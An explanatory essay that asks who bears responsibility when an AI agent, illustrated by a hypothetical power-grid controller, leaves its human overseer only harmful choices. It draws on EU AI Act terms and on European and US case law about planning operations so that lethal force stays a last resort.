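# Responsibility for AI systems that leave human overseers only harmful options

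## The problem and the legal ideas behind it

Human oversight of AI means putting people in charge of a system while it runs so that they can correct or stop it before it does harm. Most writing on the subject is about whether those people are alert and well informed enough to catch a mistake. A harder case arises when the overseer sees the problem in time but every available response will hurt somebody. Human rights judges have ruled on similar cases, in which superiors sent soldiers into situations where shooting had become almost unavoidable. Their rulings suggest that the people who arranged a situation can be in the wrong even when the person who acted last was not. It is an open question whether the same holds for the organisations that build and use AI systems.

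In a hypothetical case, an electricity company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of actions on its own, to run the switching in its regional network (the opening and closing of circuits that decides where power flows). The agent does routine switching without approval, but a human must approve any plan that could disconnect customers. A fault overloads part of the network, and the operator on shift has 40 seconds to respond to the alarm. If she approves the agent's plan, it may cut off a hospital. If she stops the agent, 60,000 homes lose power, because nothing else is balancing the network. If she does neither, protective equipment disconnects the same homes when the time runs out.

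An operator used to be able to isolate one substation from a manual control desk in about 20 seconds. This would have contained the fault with little harm to anyone, but the company had closed the desk the year before to save money.

People may come to serious harm whatever the operator does, and it is hard to see what she ought to have done instead. One might say that nobody is responsible because the harm was bad luck, or that she is responsible because she was the last person at the controls and her job was to watch the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns against this kind of oversight, which gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The other candidates for responsibility are the company that closed the desk and the firm that built the agent.

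### Developers, deployers and overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines terms for these two businesses, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or model. The Act's term is "provider", which covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, a software firm is the developer and the electricity company is the deployer.

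The line between them can move. If the electricity company had commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own name, it would have been both. There may also be more than one developer, since a firm that sells an agent often builds it on a general-purpose model that some other firm trained. (A trap for anyone who goes on to read the Act: "operator" there means a business in the supply chain, such as a provider or deployer. In a control room, and in the example, it means the person at the screen.)

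That person is the overseer, someone assigned to monitor an AI system and to approve, correct, override or stop what it does. Gaube and colleagues stress that this assignment is deliberate and requires training and a place in the organisation, and that merely being present does not make someone an overseer. The overseer is not necessarily the user. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who uses a mental health chatbot while an overseer watches the conversation for signs of danger. With AI agents, the user and the overseer are often the same person, because whoever sets the agent a task also decides on its requests for permission.

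*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines an overseer more strictly, as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. By that standard, the operator in the example may not be an overseer, at least for those 40 seconds. The looser sense, which includes anyone assigned to oversee the system, suits the question better because the problem arises when people are assigned oversight they are unable to carry out.

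In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) divide responsibility for closing that gap between developers and deployers. Developers should build interfaces that keep the overseer aware of what the agent is doing, with deliberate pauses at important points. Deployers should train their overseers, rotate them before they tire, and help them maintain their practical skills. They argue that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users. Theirs is a position paper, and it bases this claim on a reading of guidelines and interface messages, which are better evidence of what companies tell users to do than of who ends up paying for failures. Still, the division fits the example reasonably well, because the deployer decided to close the desk, and the developer's design of the agent heavily affects what happens to the network when someone stops it.

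### Approving and supervising

The operator has a button to approve and a button to stop, and they give her different kinds of power. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. If she does nothing, a system behind a gate waits, while a system with a switch carries on by default, so she can only prevent or change what it would otherwise have done. The older terms are "human in the loop" for a gate and "human on the loop" for a switch.

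An established scale of automation places the two arrangements one step apart. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the human's role in kind, from a necessary cause of the outcome to an outside check on it. The change matters for blame because people and legal systems often judge someone who approved a harmful action at a gate differently from someone who failed to stop one with a switch.

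The operator in the example both supervises the routine switching and approves the dangerous plans. Baum and Laux accept that combining these jobs is sometimes unavoidable but see a drawback, because a person who is part of a process loses some of the detachment she needs to judge it.

Having a human involved does not by itself make either arrangement safe. Approval is the stronger control, but it is slower and turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Supervision is quicker but relies on vigilance, which fades. When an agent works through a long task, approving each action is unworkable, and practice seems to be shifting toward supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes data from the AI company Anthropic on people who use its coding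 agent. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without checking each step, but they also interrupt it more often when something looks odd. That may be sensible with software, where users can usually undo a bad edit, but mistakes with electricity are harder to undo.

The value of a stop button also depends on what happens after someone presses it. The AI Act requires that the overseers of high-risk systems be able to interrupt them so that they halt "in a safe state", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The operator's button does stop the agent, but the network then has no safe state to go to. The manual desk used to serve as its fallback, the engineering term for a safe condition or manual procedure for use when the automatic system fails or stops.

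The usual remedies for weak oversight therefore do not solve this problem. Ditz and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, set out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to intervene, be in control of her own actions, and have the right intentions. An operator who meets all four conditions still faces the same two buttons. She has, roughly, a forced choice, in which every option, including inaction, is likely to do serious harm.

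Earlier decisions, which were other people's to make, might have helped her. Baum and Laux describe "anticipatory" control, in which someone sets a system's limits before it runs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from slower, "systemic" oversight, which can lead the organisation to redesign the system or change how it arranges work around it. A systemic review months before the alarm might have saved the desk.

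### Justification, excuse and fault

Lawyers try to distinguish two reasons for calling the operator blameless, justification and excuse. Conduct is justified when it was permissible in the circumstances. If she stops the agent because she soundly judges that a blackout will do less harm than a hospital losing power, she can say that she did right. Conduct is excused when it was wrong but the person does not deserve blame for it. If a garbled alarm message confuses her into approving the plan and the hospital loses power, she has picked the worse option, but few people would blame her, given that she had 40 seconds and a misleading screen.

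An excuse applies only to the person who has it. The operator's confusion does not excuse the managers who closed the desk, who had months to think and no alarm to respond to. The operator's justification for stopping the agent is also limited to her choice between the two buttons, although it can seem to show that nobody did anything wrong that evening. Stopping the agent was right only given the options that remained, and her justification does not extend to whoever had removed a better one.

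None of this shows that the company was at fault. A person is at fault when it is fair to blame them for what they chose or for how little care they took. The most serious grade of fault is intending the harm. Below that is recklessness, which means running a risk that one knows to be unreasonable, and then negligence, which means overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed and dealt with. If the company's engineers had warned that without the desk there would be no safe way to stop the agent, and the managers went ahead regardless, that looks reckless. If nobody thought to ask, it looks negligent. If the managers commissioned a careful study that found the danger remote, they may not be at fault at all, even though the homes still went dark. Their wish to save money doesn't settle much either, because every safety measure costs money and no company buys all of them.

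Some laws also make a business pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so the party that pays may not be the culpable one.

### What the two legal systems protect

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among European states, protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has broken the treaty. When agents of a state kill someone, the state is in breach of Article 2 unless the force was "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend a person from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection.

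According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025), the article also requires states to take appropriate steps to safeguard life, through regulation and sometimes through preventive action, and to investigate deaths that may have breached it. The duty to safeguard life does not guarantee anyone absolute safety, but it extends to any activity in which life may be at stake, "whether public or not", and the court has found such duties in connection with hospitals, industrial disasters, trains and building sites.

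In the best-known ruling on planning, *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conduct of the soldiers who fired but found a breach in how the authorities had organised the operation. The court also held that force may be "justified" where it rests on an honest belief, held for good reasons, that later proves mistaken. Many criminal lawyers would treat such a mistake as an excuse, so the court's vocabulary is not a reliable guide to the distinction above.

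In the United States, the corresponding rule is the Fourth Amendment. It prohibits unreasonable seizures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) explains, and a police shooting can be one. The force must be objectively reasonable, and courts judge this from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene who knew what the officer knew at the time. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court told lower courts to consider the events before the shot as well, but did not decide whether an officer's role in creating the danger counts against him.

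The two systems also differ in whom the case is against. In Strasbourg it is the state, so the court examines the conduct of commanders and planners as well as that of the person who fired. But a breach by the state is separate from anyone's criminal guilt, which the court does not decide. In an American case such as *Barnes*, where the dead man's mother sued the officer who shot him, the focus is naturally on what that one person did.

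The rulings on planning and on reasonable force concern soldiers and police. A control-room operator does not shoot anyone, a power cut is not a seizure, and the electricity company may be a private business, which neither the Convention nor the Fourth Amendment ordinarily binds directly. No known judgment applies either body of law to a person overseeing an AI system, so extending them that far is an argument by analogy and has to be tested. The analogy is attractive because in both settings one person acts last, under pressure, in a situation that other people arranged. Its strength depends first on what the Strasbourg judges required of the people who arranged the situation.

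## The duty to plan an operation so that force is a last resort

The requirement goes back to a shooting in Gibraltar, a British territory at the southern tip of Spain. On the afternoon of 6 March 1988, British soldiers killed three members of the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car they had parked. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) contains a detailed account of the day, much of it from an inquest that heard 79 witnesses. The judges agreed on almost all of the facts, even though they disagreed about the planning.

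### The shootings in Gibraltar

The British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities had known since about the start of that year that the IRA was planning an attack. Their intelligence indicated a car bomb at the changing of the guard on Tuesday 8 March. The SAS, an army special forces unit, assisted Gibraltar's police commissioner. His written order for the operation listed its aims as protecting life, foiling the attack and arresting the attackers.

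At midnight before the shootings, officials briefed the police and soldiers. They said the attackers would be Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, an expert bomb-maker, who would almost certainly be armed and would drive the bomb in at the last moment. The officials thought it unlikely that the team would first park an empty "blocking" car to reserve the space. They also thought a radio-controlled bomb much more likely than one on a timer, because a timer bomb at Enniskillen had recently caused many civilian casualties and they believed the IRA wanted to avoid a repeat. The police remembered hearing about both kinds, but the soldiers remembered only what their commander called a "button job", a bomb that any of the suspects could set off with one press.

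Savage parked a white Renault in the target area at about 12.45 the next day, but the surveillance team did not firmly identify him until after 14.00. McCann and Farrell walked over the border at about 14.30. The three met, looked at the car and walked away. Soldier G, the bomb-disposal adviser, then spent less than two minutes examining the Renault from the outside. He noticed a rusty aerial on a newish car and reported a "suspect car bomb", by which he meant that he could not rule one out. The four soldiers in the street received this as a report of a definite bomb.

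At 15.40 the commissioner signed a form handing control to the soldiers so that they could make the arrests. Minutes later, two of them closed in on McCann and Farrell outside a petrol station. McCann looked back and moved his hand across his body, and Farrell grabbed at her handbag. The soldiers thought each was going for a button and fired twelve shots between them. The other two soldiers shot Savage nearby when he spun round and moved his arm towards his jacket pocket, hitting him with sixteen bullets.

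The Renault had been a blocking car after all. The real bomb, 64 kilograms of Semtex with two timers, turned up two days later in a car park in Marbella.

The inquest jury found by nine votes to two that the soldiers had killed lawfully. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before they reached the court, found no breach of the right to life, by eleven votes to six. The court found that there had been a breach, by ten votes to nine.

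### Clearing the soldiers and faulting the operation

The dead suspects' families alleged that the British authorities had planned the killings. All nineteen judges rejected this for lack of evidence. The court still had to decide whether the soldiers had used no more force than they needed to protect people, and whether the authorities had met their planning duty, which is the duty to plan and control an operation "so as to minimise, to the greatest extent possible, recourse to lethal force".

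The judges also agreed that the soldiers' actions did not "in themselves" breach Article 2, because the soldiers had honestly believed, with good reason, that they had to shoot to stop a bomb from going off. To demand more of them would be unrealistic and might cost lives, including their own. But their good reasons consisted largely of what their superiors had told them, so clearing them on the basis of that belief raised the question of how they had come to hold it.

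In the majority's view, the authorities made their first mistake at the border. They had photographs of the suspects, knew their names and aliases, and had a surveillance team at the crossing and an arrest group nearby. They still let the three in, in order to catch them all together with enough evidence for a trial. The government argued that suspects arrested at the border might have had to go free for lack of evidence, and could then have tried again. The majority answered that the danger to the people of Gibraltar outweighed the consequences of a weak prosecution. The court had already rejected the claim that the authorities knew there was no bomb in the car, so the majority concluded that they had seriously miscalculated. Given what the authorities believed about the suspects, letting them in made a fatal shooting foreseeable and perhaps likely.

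The majority next criticised the planners for leaving no room for error in the briefing. Nearly everything the soldiers had been told was false, but the court did not hold that against the planners, since each assumption had been possible on limited intelligence. The attack was not due for two days, so the suspects might well have been scouting. The description of the bomb as a "button job" was also an oversimplification. An expert at the inquest had explained that such a transmitter had two power switches besides the button that sent the signal, and that leaving both on risked flat batteries or an accidental explosion. Soldier G's suspicion about the car had also been passed to the soldiers on the street as a certainty. The majority held that by presenting guesses as facts, the authorities had made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

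The army's training made this worse. The soldiers had been trained to keep shooting, once they opened fire, until the suspect was dead, so any error in the briefing was likely to be fatal. The majority concluded that the authorities owed the suspects "the greatest of care" in checking information before giving it to soldiers trained this way. It also doubted whether anyone had taught the soldiers to consider wounding a suspect instead. It contrasted them with the Gibraltar police, under whose firearms guide each officer decided for himself whether to shoot, based on the conditions at the time.

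The majority found a breach on the three failures taken together. It did not say that any one of them would have been enough, and it called the border decision merely a relevant factor. It found that the killings were not "absolutely necessary", although the soldiers who carried them out had reasonably thought they were. These findings are consistent because the court was judging the state as a whole. A soldier who sees a hand move has perhaps a second to decide, and shooting may be the only safe course he has left. The state had weeks of warning and could have planned the operation so that he never faced that decision.

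In *McCann*, the court awarded the families their legal costs in Strasbourg but no damages, because the three people killed had intended to plant a bomb. It did not say which officials were at fault or how badly, so the judgment does not show that any particular planner was culpable.

### The dissenting judges

The nine dissenters, who included the court's president, Rolv Ryssdal, thought the planners had done nothing wrong either. They began by warning against hindsight. The authorities had to decide with incomplete information, and the suspects were deliberately hiding much of what was missing. Judges should call a decision culpable only if another course was preferable on what the authorities knew at the time, not because it would have turned out better.

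That is surely the right test, and the majority mostly met it. Soldier G knew on the day that he had only a suspicion, and the planners knew that the parade was two days off. The court also assumed that the relevant officials must have known how radio detonators worked. The majority was less careful when it suggested that the suspects seemed unlikely to blow up the car while walking towards the border. It had no good answer to the dissenters, who replied that the question was how the suspects might react once they realised they were about to be arrested, and that nothing in the IRA's record made it safe to assume restraint.

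The dissenters repeated the government's argument against arresting the three suspects at the border. If the police had then had to release them, the IRA would have known that Gibraltar was on its guard, and its next attempt might have succeeded. The majority answered in a sentence or two, weighing a bomb in the town against a failed prosecution but saying little about a second attack, which was the more serious worry. The majority still had a better case than its reasoning showed. The dissenters insisted that once the car was parked, the authorities had to assume the worst, and that doing otherwise would have been reckless. It is hard to see why the same did not apply when the suspects were arriving. A planner who is prepared to let a bomb into the town for the sake of a better trial cannot easily cite the danger of that bomb an hour later as the reason nobody could take chances.

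The dissenters also argued that an accurate briefing would have changed nothing, because a soldier who thinks there may be a bomb and that the man in front of him may be reaching for the button will shoot just as surely as one who is certain, given how grave the consequences of being wrong are. This is their strongest point, and the majority did not answer it directly or try to show that the suspects would have lived if the soldiers had been told the truth.

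The dissenters themselves thought that the outcome had depended on chance. A police car's siren may have made McCann and Farrell turn round, and the soldiers might otherwise have arrested everybody without firing. But if so much depended on how a soldier read a hand movement, what he had heard about buttons probably mattered too. The siren was also only partly bad luck. The commissioner had asked for police transport after handing over control, and the controller who recalled the patrol car could not tell its crew why, so they switched the siren on when they were stuck in traffic. This shows only that better planning might have saved the three. The court found a breach without proof that it would have, whereas a national court would usually want such proof before ordering anyone to pay compensation for a death.

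On the training, the dissenters pointed out that a wounded suspect can still press a button. They cited evidence that the SAS had arrested terrorists without killing them in the great majority of its past operations, and they objected to the majority's description of the soldiers' response as a reflex. The majority's criticism of the training was poorly supported. Ministers had certified that disclosing details of the training would harm the public interest, so the inquest could not examine it properly, and the court criticised the authorities partly because it was "not clear" what the soldiers had learned. The criticism still holds where it links the training to the briefing. Even if there are good reasons to train people to shoot to kill, that training makes it more important to be careful about what they are told before they are sent out.

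The dissenters also observed that the suspects had chosen to put themselves in danger by setting out to commit mass murder. Most of the people who died in the later cases had not chosen to put themselves in danger.

### How far the duty extends

The European Court of Human Rights adopted this doctrine by a single vote and has kept to it for three decades. In its guide to Article 2, the court describes the current test as whether the authorities took appropriate care to minimise any risk to life and "were not negligent in their choice of action". The law has also absorbed the dissenters' worry about hindsight. The court now says that it will not substitute its own view for that of an officer who had to react in the heat of the moment, and that it examines an operation more strictly the more control the authorities had over events.

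*Ergi v. Turkey* (1998) extended the duty to bystanders. Turkish security forces had laid an ambush near a village for fighters of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and a bullet killed a woman who lived there. The court could not establish who had fired it, but still found Turkey responsible because its forces had taken too few precautions to protect the villagers, including from PKK return fire. A planner can therefore be responsible for harm that an opponent directly causes, if the plan exposed people to it.

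In February 2005 the court applied the same reasoning to air attacks during the war in Chechnya. In one case, Russian jets had bombed a convoy of civilians. In another, *Isayeva v. Russia*, the air force had dropped heavy bombs on the village of Katyr-Yurt while people were still living there. The court accepted that the army could have had good reason to act against the fighters in the village, but found a breach because the planners had not taken the necessary care to protect civilian lives, above all in their choice of weapon.

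The choice of equipment can also leave people on the ground with only bad options. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), security forces used machine guns against a violent demonstration. They had no batons, riot shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas, and someone had decided long before that day what equipment they would have. Poor instructions can do similar damage. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), officers shot and seriously injured a driver who had run a red light, during a chaotic police chase. The court partly blamed the lack of clear rules and training, which had left each officer to improvise.

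The Moscow theatre siege is the closest of these cases to a forced choice. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), more than 40 attackers held over 900 people for three days in October 2002. They had booby-trapped the building and placed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages. The security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation, waited a few minutes for it to take effect and stormed the building. More than 730 hostages survived. By an official count at the end of that year, 129 died, nearly all from causes other than gunshots.

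The court did not condemn the decision to use gas. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Region* page, it found that the authorities had every reason to see a forced intervention as the "lesser evil", and that the gas made an explosion less likely. But it found a breach in the rescue that followed. Evacuation started late, the services shared too little information and coordinated badly on the spot, and there was too little medical treatment and equipment at the scene. Before the assault, officials had been checking whether the hospitals could take patients with gunshot and blast injuries. The survivors and relatives said that nobody had told the medical staff what the gas was.

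Under *Finogenov*, a choice between evils may be correct even though the people who prepared for it may have done too little to limit the harm that the lesser evil was bound to cause. The case also extends the planning duty beyond the use of force to the medical response, including the ambulances and the antidote.

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered an operation by several state agencies to free hundreds of hostages from a school in Beslan from 1 to 4 September 2004. Security forces fired tank guns, grenade launchers and flame-throwers at the building while hostages were still inside. This time the court found that the force itself had gone beyond what was absolutely necessary.

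In the ruling, the court also explains how strictly it reviews such operations. It examines planning more closely when the authorities had time to reflect and prepare, when they could have drawn on a general emergency plan, and when the danger was predictable. It also examines what happened outside the building, where the rescuers were in control, more closely than what happened inside. It leaves broad political choices about how to fight terrorism to governments and concentrates on operational decisions that directly affect people's lives.

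*Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011) shows a limit to the duty to plan. During violent protests at the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa, demonstrators attacked a police vehicle, and a young officer inside it shot one of them dead. The court accepted that he had honestly believed his life was in danger. By ten votes to seven, it also rejected the complaint about the planning of the policing, because the organisers had expected disorder in the city but could not have predicted an attack of that kind at that place. The seven dissenting votes suggest that much depends on whether one asks if disorder in general was foreseeable or if this particular attack was.

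### Shootings at sea

In *Alkhatib and Others v. Greece* (2024), Greek coastguard officers fired several shots at a boat carrying migrants and fatally wounded a passenger. The European Court of Human Rights found the shooting unjustified. It also faulted Greece's legal framework because it was unclear which rules governed potentially lethal force in such operations.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Almukhlas et Al-Maliki c. Grèce* (2025) is closer to *McCann*. In August 2015 a patrol boat spotted a yacht heading for the island of Symi. Sixteen days earlier, the head of Symi's port authority had reported the same yacht to prosecutors after it fled a similar patrol and migrants turned up nearby. According to the government, he and other officers boarded the yacht and fought with its two skippers, one of whom seized an officer's gun and fired it. The port chief shot at that skipper's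 legs to stop him. The bullet grazed the skipper's feet, went through a wooden partition and killed a boy who was hiding with other passengers in the cabin below. The boy's parents disputed much of this, including that the skipper had taken the gun.

The judges could not establish enough of the facts to find that the officer had used excessive force. In *Asking migrants to document their killing*, Geraki Trimi (2025) examines how they reached that result and objects that the dead boy's family had to prove what happened during an operation that the state ran and then failed to investigate properly.

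The planning was easier to judge. The coastguards knew, or should have known, that the yacht was carrying migrants, but they had not considered that some might be out of sight. The court saw no sign that anyone had prepared the operation, specifically supervised it or assessed the risks of using guns on a crowded boat. Refugee Support Aegean's *ECHR condemns Greece over deadly coast guard shooting*, from the family's lawyers, stresses the finding that protecting the passengers' lives was neither an aim nor a priority of the operation.

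In *McCann* the court had cleared the men who fired, whereas in *Almukhlas* it could not tell whether the shot was excessive but still found a breach in the planning. A court can therefore find fault with the preparation even when the last few seconds remain in dispute, as they often do after a fatal accident.

Neither Greek case changed the test. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2* page, a selection of notable rulings up to November 2026, includes *Alkhatib* but not *Almukhlas*, perhaps because the later judgment applied settled law to new facts. Several of the newer entries about the police concern a different problem, the deaths of people whom officers had held face down.

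### United Nations standards

A UN congress on crime adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in September 1990. They are not a treaty, but courts use them as a guide, and the *McCann* judgment quotes several. Under the principles, police may intentionally use firearms to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must normally identify themselves and give a warning first, and an independent authority must be able to review what they did.

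Those provisions cover the moment of firing and its aftermath, but others in the same document apply earlier. Under Principle 2, governments should give officers shields, helmets and non-lethal weapons so that they need guns less. The Turkish forces in *Güleç* lacked this equipment. Principle 24 makes superior officers responsible if they knew, or should have known, that people under their command were using force unlawfully, and they did not do all they could to stop it. This is a narrower idea than the one in *McCann* because it applies only where the subordinates did wrong.

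General Comment 36, which the UN Human Rights Committee issued in 2018, is closer to the Strasbourg approach. The committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most of the world's states, including the United States. Its comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty but do not strictly bind states. General Comment 36 says states should have procedures for planning law enforcement actions to minimise the risk to human life, and should supply police who control crowds with less-lethal equipment. It gives the planning duty a basis beyond European law, but offers little help in deciding when planning was bad enough to be a breach. The Strasbourg cases remain the main source for that.

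### The elements of the duty

As the Strasbourg court has developed it, the planning duty has these elements:

- It falls on the state whose authorities prepare and run an operation in which someone may foreseeably die, and it protects suspects as well as bystanders.
- The authorities must consider acting early, while a safer course is still open.
- They must check the information they pass on and make its uncertainty plain to the people who will act on it.
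- They must provide clear rules, along with training and equipment that allow responses short of killing.
- They must think about who else might get hurt, and prepare to rescue and treat the injured.
- The standard is appropriate care, given what they knew or should have known. It rises with the time, control and warning they had.
- The state can be in breach even if the person who used force did nothing wrong.

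## How earlier mistakes affect the judgement of a later shooting in United States law

When police in the United States shoot someone, the victim or their family usually sues the officer under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. They can also sue the city or county that employs the officer, but judges generally examine the officer's conduct first. Mistakes before the shooting therefore matter only if a court can connect them to what that officer did or treat them as a separate legal wrong.

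Judges have disagreed for decades about how an officer's earlier mistakes should affect the judgement of a later shooting, partly because two questions get mixed up. The first is whether a court may consider anything that happened before the officer was in danger. The second is whether it may hold against the officer that his earlier actions helped create the danger (American lawyers call this "officer-created jeopardy"). A court can consider the whole encounter and still refuse to count the created danger against him.

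### Two seconds on a doorsill

On 28 April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a toll road outside Houston, stopped a car for unpaid tolls. The driver, Ashtian Barnes, had no licence with him and said his girlfriend had rented the car. Felix said he smelled marijuana and told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but then switched the ignition back on. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn and shouted twice at Barnes not to move. Two seconds after stepping onto the doorsill, he fired the first of two shots inside the car. His head was above the roof, so he could not see what he was shooting at. Barnes managed to stop the car and died at the scene.

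The lower courts decided the case on those two seconds. Barnes's mother sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied its "moment-of-threat" rule, under which judges considered only the danger at the time of the shot. Felix won because a man clinging to a moving car can reasonably fear for his life, and under the rule the court could not consider how he came to be there. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the ruling and a separate opinion attacking the rule. He said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered all the facts.

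In May 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the moment-of-threat rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the inquiry into a use of force "has no time limit", although the moment of the shot will often matter most. Earlier events count because they affect how a reasonable officer would have understood later ones, and they can help either side. As an example that favoured the police, she cited a 2014 case in which officers shot a driver whose car had almost come to a standstill. The court found the shooting justified partly because he had spent the previous five minutes fleeing at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 miles an hour.

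Felix tried to make the case about danger that an officer creates. His lawyers accepted that courts could consider earlier events, but argued that the Fifth Circuit had only barred them from asking whether an officer's own error had produced the need to shoot, and that it was right to do so. The Supreme Court declined to decide this because the lower courts had looked only at the last two seconds and had never considered whether it mattered that Felix stepped onto the doorsill.

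Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the ruling but wrote separately about what an officer can do when a driver pulls away. The officer can let the car go, and perhaps lose someone dangerous. The officer can chase it, but Kavanaugh cited a newspaper's count of more than 500 bystanders killed in chases between 2017 and 2022. Shooting at the tyres often fails and can cause a crash, and jumping onto the car may kill the officer. Kavanaugh concluded that the officer "has no particularly good or safe options".

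He comes close to describing a forced choice, but he makes the situation look more desperate than it was. Felix had the car's number plate and had called for backup, and the known offence carried a fine of at most $250. Kavanaugh was right that the police might not have found Barnes later and that a fleeing driver may be hiding something worse. Every option carried some risk, but letting Barnes go looks much less likely to have killed anyone that afternoon than climbing onto a moving car with a gun in one hand.

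### The same judge reaches the opposite result

The case went back to the same three appeals judges, and on 18 September 2025 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Felix again. Higginbotham wrote that Felix had faced "a split-second decision between only bad options". If Felix had stayed on the road, Barnes might have hit him with the car or started a rush-hour chase. By stepping onto the car, Felix could at least hang on and order Barnes to stop. The judges found each of Felix's actions reasonable in turn, from the traffic stop to the second shot.

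This reasoning let the court again avoid the question of officer-created danger. If jumping onto the doorsill was reasonable, the court had no earlier mistake to weigh against the shooting. The ruling therefore offers no guidance on officers who carelessly create danger.

Barnes's mother returned to the Supreme Court in February 2026. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, her lawyers, Fomby and Fomby, complained that the appeals judges had decided the case without full written arguments, although all the parties had told the judges that they were not yet in a position to decide it. The lawyers also pointed out that Higginbotham had contradicted his 2024 opinion, in which he wrote that the lethal force "preceded any real threat to Officer Felix's safety". They were arguing for a client, but the court records clearly show the reversal. Higginbotham relied heavily on Kavanaugh's opinion the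 second time and did not explain why he had changed his mind.

In the petition, the lawyers attacked what they called a new "risk of flight" rule, which they argued would let officers shoot almost any driver who tries to leave. They did not ask the justices to settle the question of created danger. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 27 April shows that the justices refused to hear the case. The refusal leaves Felix's victory in place but sets no precedent, so the question he had raised remains open.

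### The end of the provocation rule

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, used to hold officers liable even for a reasonable act of self-defence if they had intentionally or recklessly provoked the confrontation and the provocation itself violated the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court abolished this "provocation rule" in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017), but its decision did not settle whether the officers in that case were liable on other grounds.

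Angel Mendez and Jennifer Garcia lived in a one-room shed behind a woman's house. Sheriff's deputies looking for a man who had broken his parole were told at a briefing that a couple lived in the back garden. Two of the deputies, Conley and Pederson, approached the shed with guns drawn. They had no warrant, nobody had consented to a search and there was no emergency. Conley went in without announcing himself. Mendez, who had been asleep, picked up a BB gun (a type of air gun) to move it off the futon, and it ended up pointing roughly towards the deputies, who opened fire. Mendez was shot about ten times and lost much of one leg below the knee, and Garcia was hit in the back and hand.

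The trial judge found that the deputies had acted reasonably when they fired, but awarded about $4 million under the provocation rule. The Supreme Court rejected the rule 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* page. In the Court's view, an unlawful entry just before a reasonable shooting does not make the shooting excessive, and the Ninth Circuit was using a separate violation to "manufacture" an excessive force claim.

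Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the court that the couple might still recover damages from the deputies for injuries that the unlawful entry had "proximately" caused. A wrong is the proximate cause of an injury when the two are linked closely enough that it makes sense to hold the wrongdoer responsible, which usually depends on whether the injury was foreseeable. The court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the entry had proximately caused the couple's injuries.

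The deputies then argued that their only mistake was failing to get a warrant, and that a warrant would have changed nothing because they would have entered with the same guns and met the same BB gun. Gould (2018), writing for the appeals court in *Mendez v. Conley*, replied that the Fourth Amendment obliges officers to stay out of people's homes unless they have a warrant, consent or an emergency, rather than obliging them to get warrants. The proper comparison was therefore with what would have happened if the deputies had stayed outside, in which case nobody would have been shot. The outcome of a case can thus depend on how a court describes the earlier mistake.

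The deputies also blamed Mendez for moving the gun, but the judges held that an innocent movement did not break the chain of causation, because officers are required to stay out partly so that they don't misread such movements. Gould upheld damages against Pederson as well as Conley, although Pederson had not gone inside, because anyone who plays an integral part in an unlawful search shares liability for it. The couple kept their award, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case again in March 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Los Angeles County, California v. Mendez* page.

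The couple could not recover under federal law for one earlier mistake, the deputies' failure to knock and announce themselves. The Ninth Circuit agreed that this was a violation, but the deputies had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. Earlier cases had made it clear that the deputies could not enter, but not that they had to knock in quite these circumstances. A claimant relying on *Mendez* therefore needs an earlier violation, a clear precedent and a foreseeable injury.

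### Arguments over created danger

Many dangerous mistakes violate nobody's rights at the time. An officer may stand in front of a car, or rush at an armed and confused man instead of waiting behind a wall. Jumping onto a doorsill during a lawful stop is also hard to describe as a separate violation. *Mendez* offers little help to the victims of such mistakes. Under federal law, they need a court to consider the danger the officer created when it decides whether the shooting itself was reasonable.

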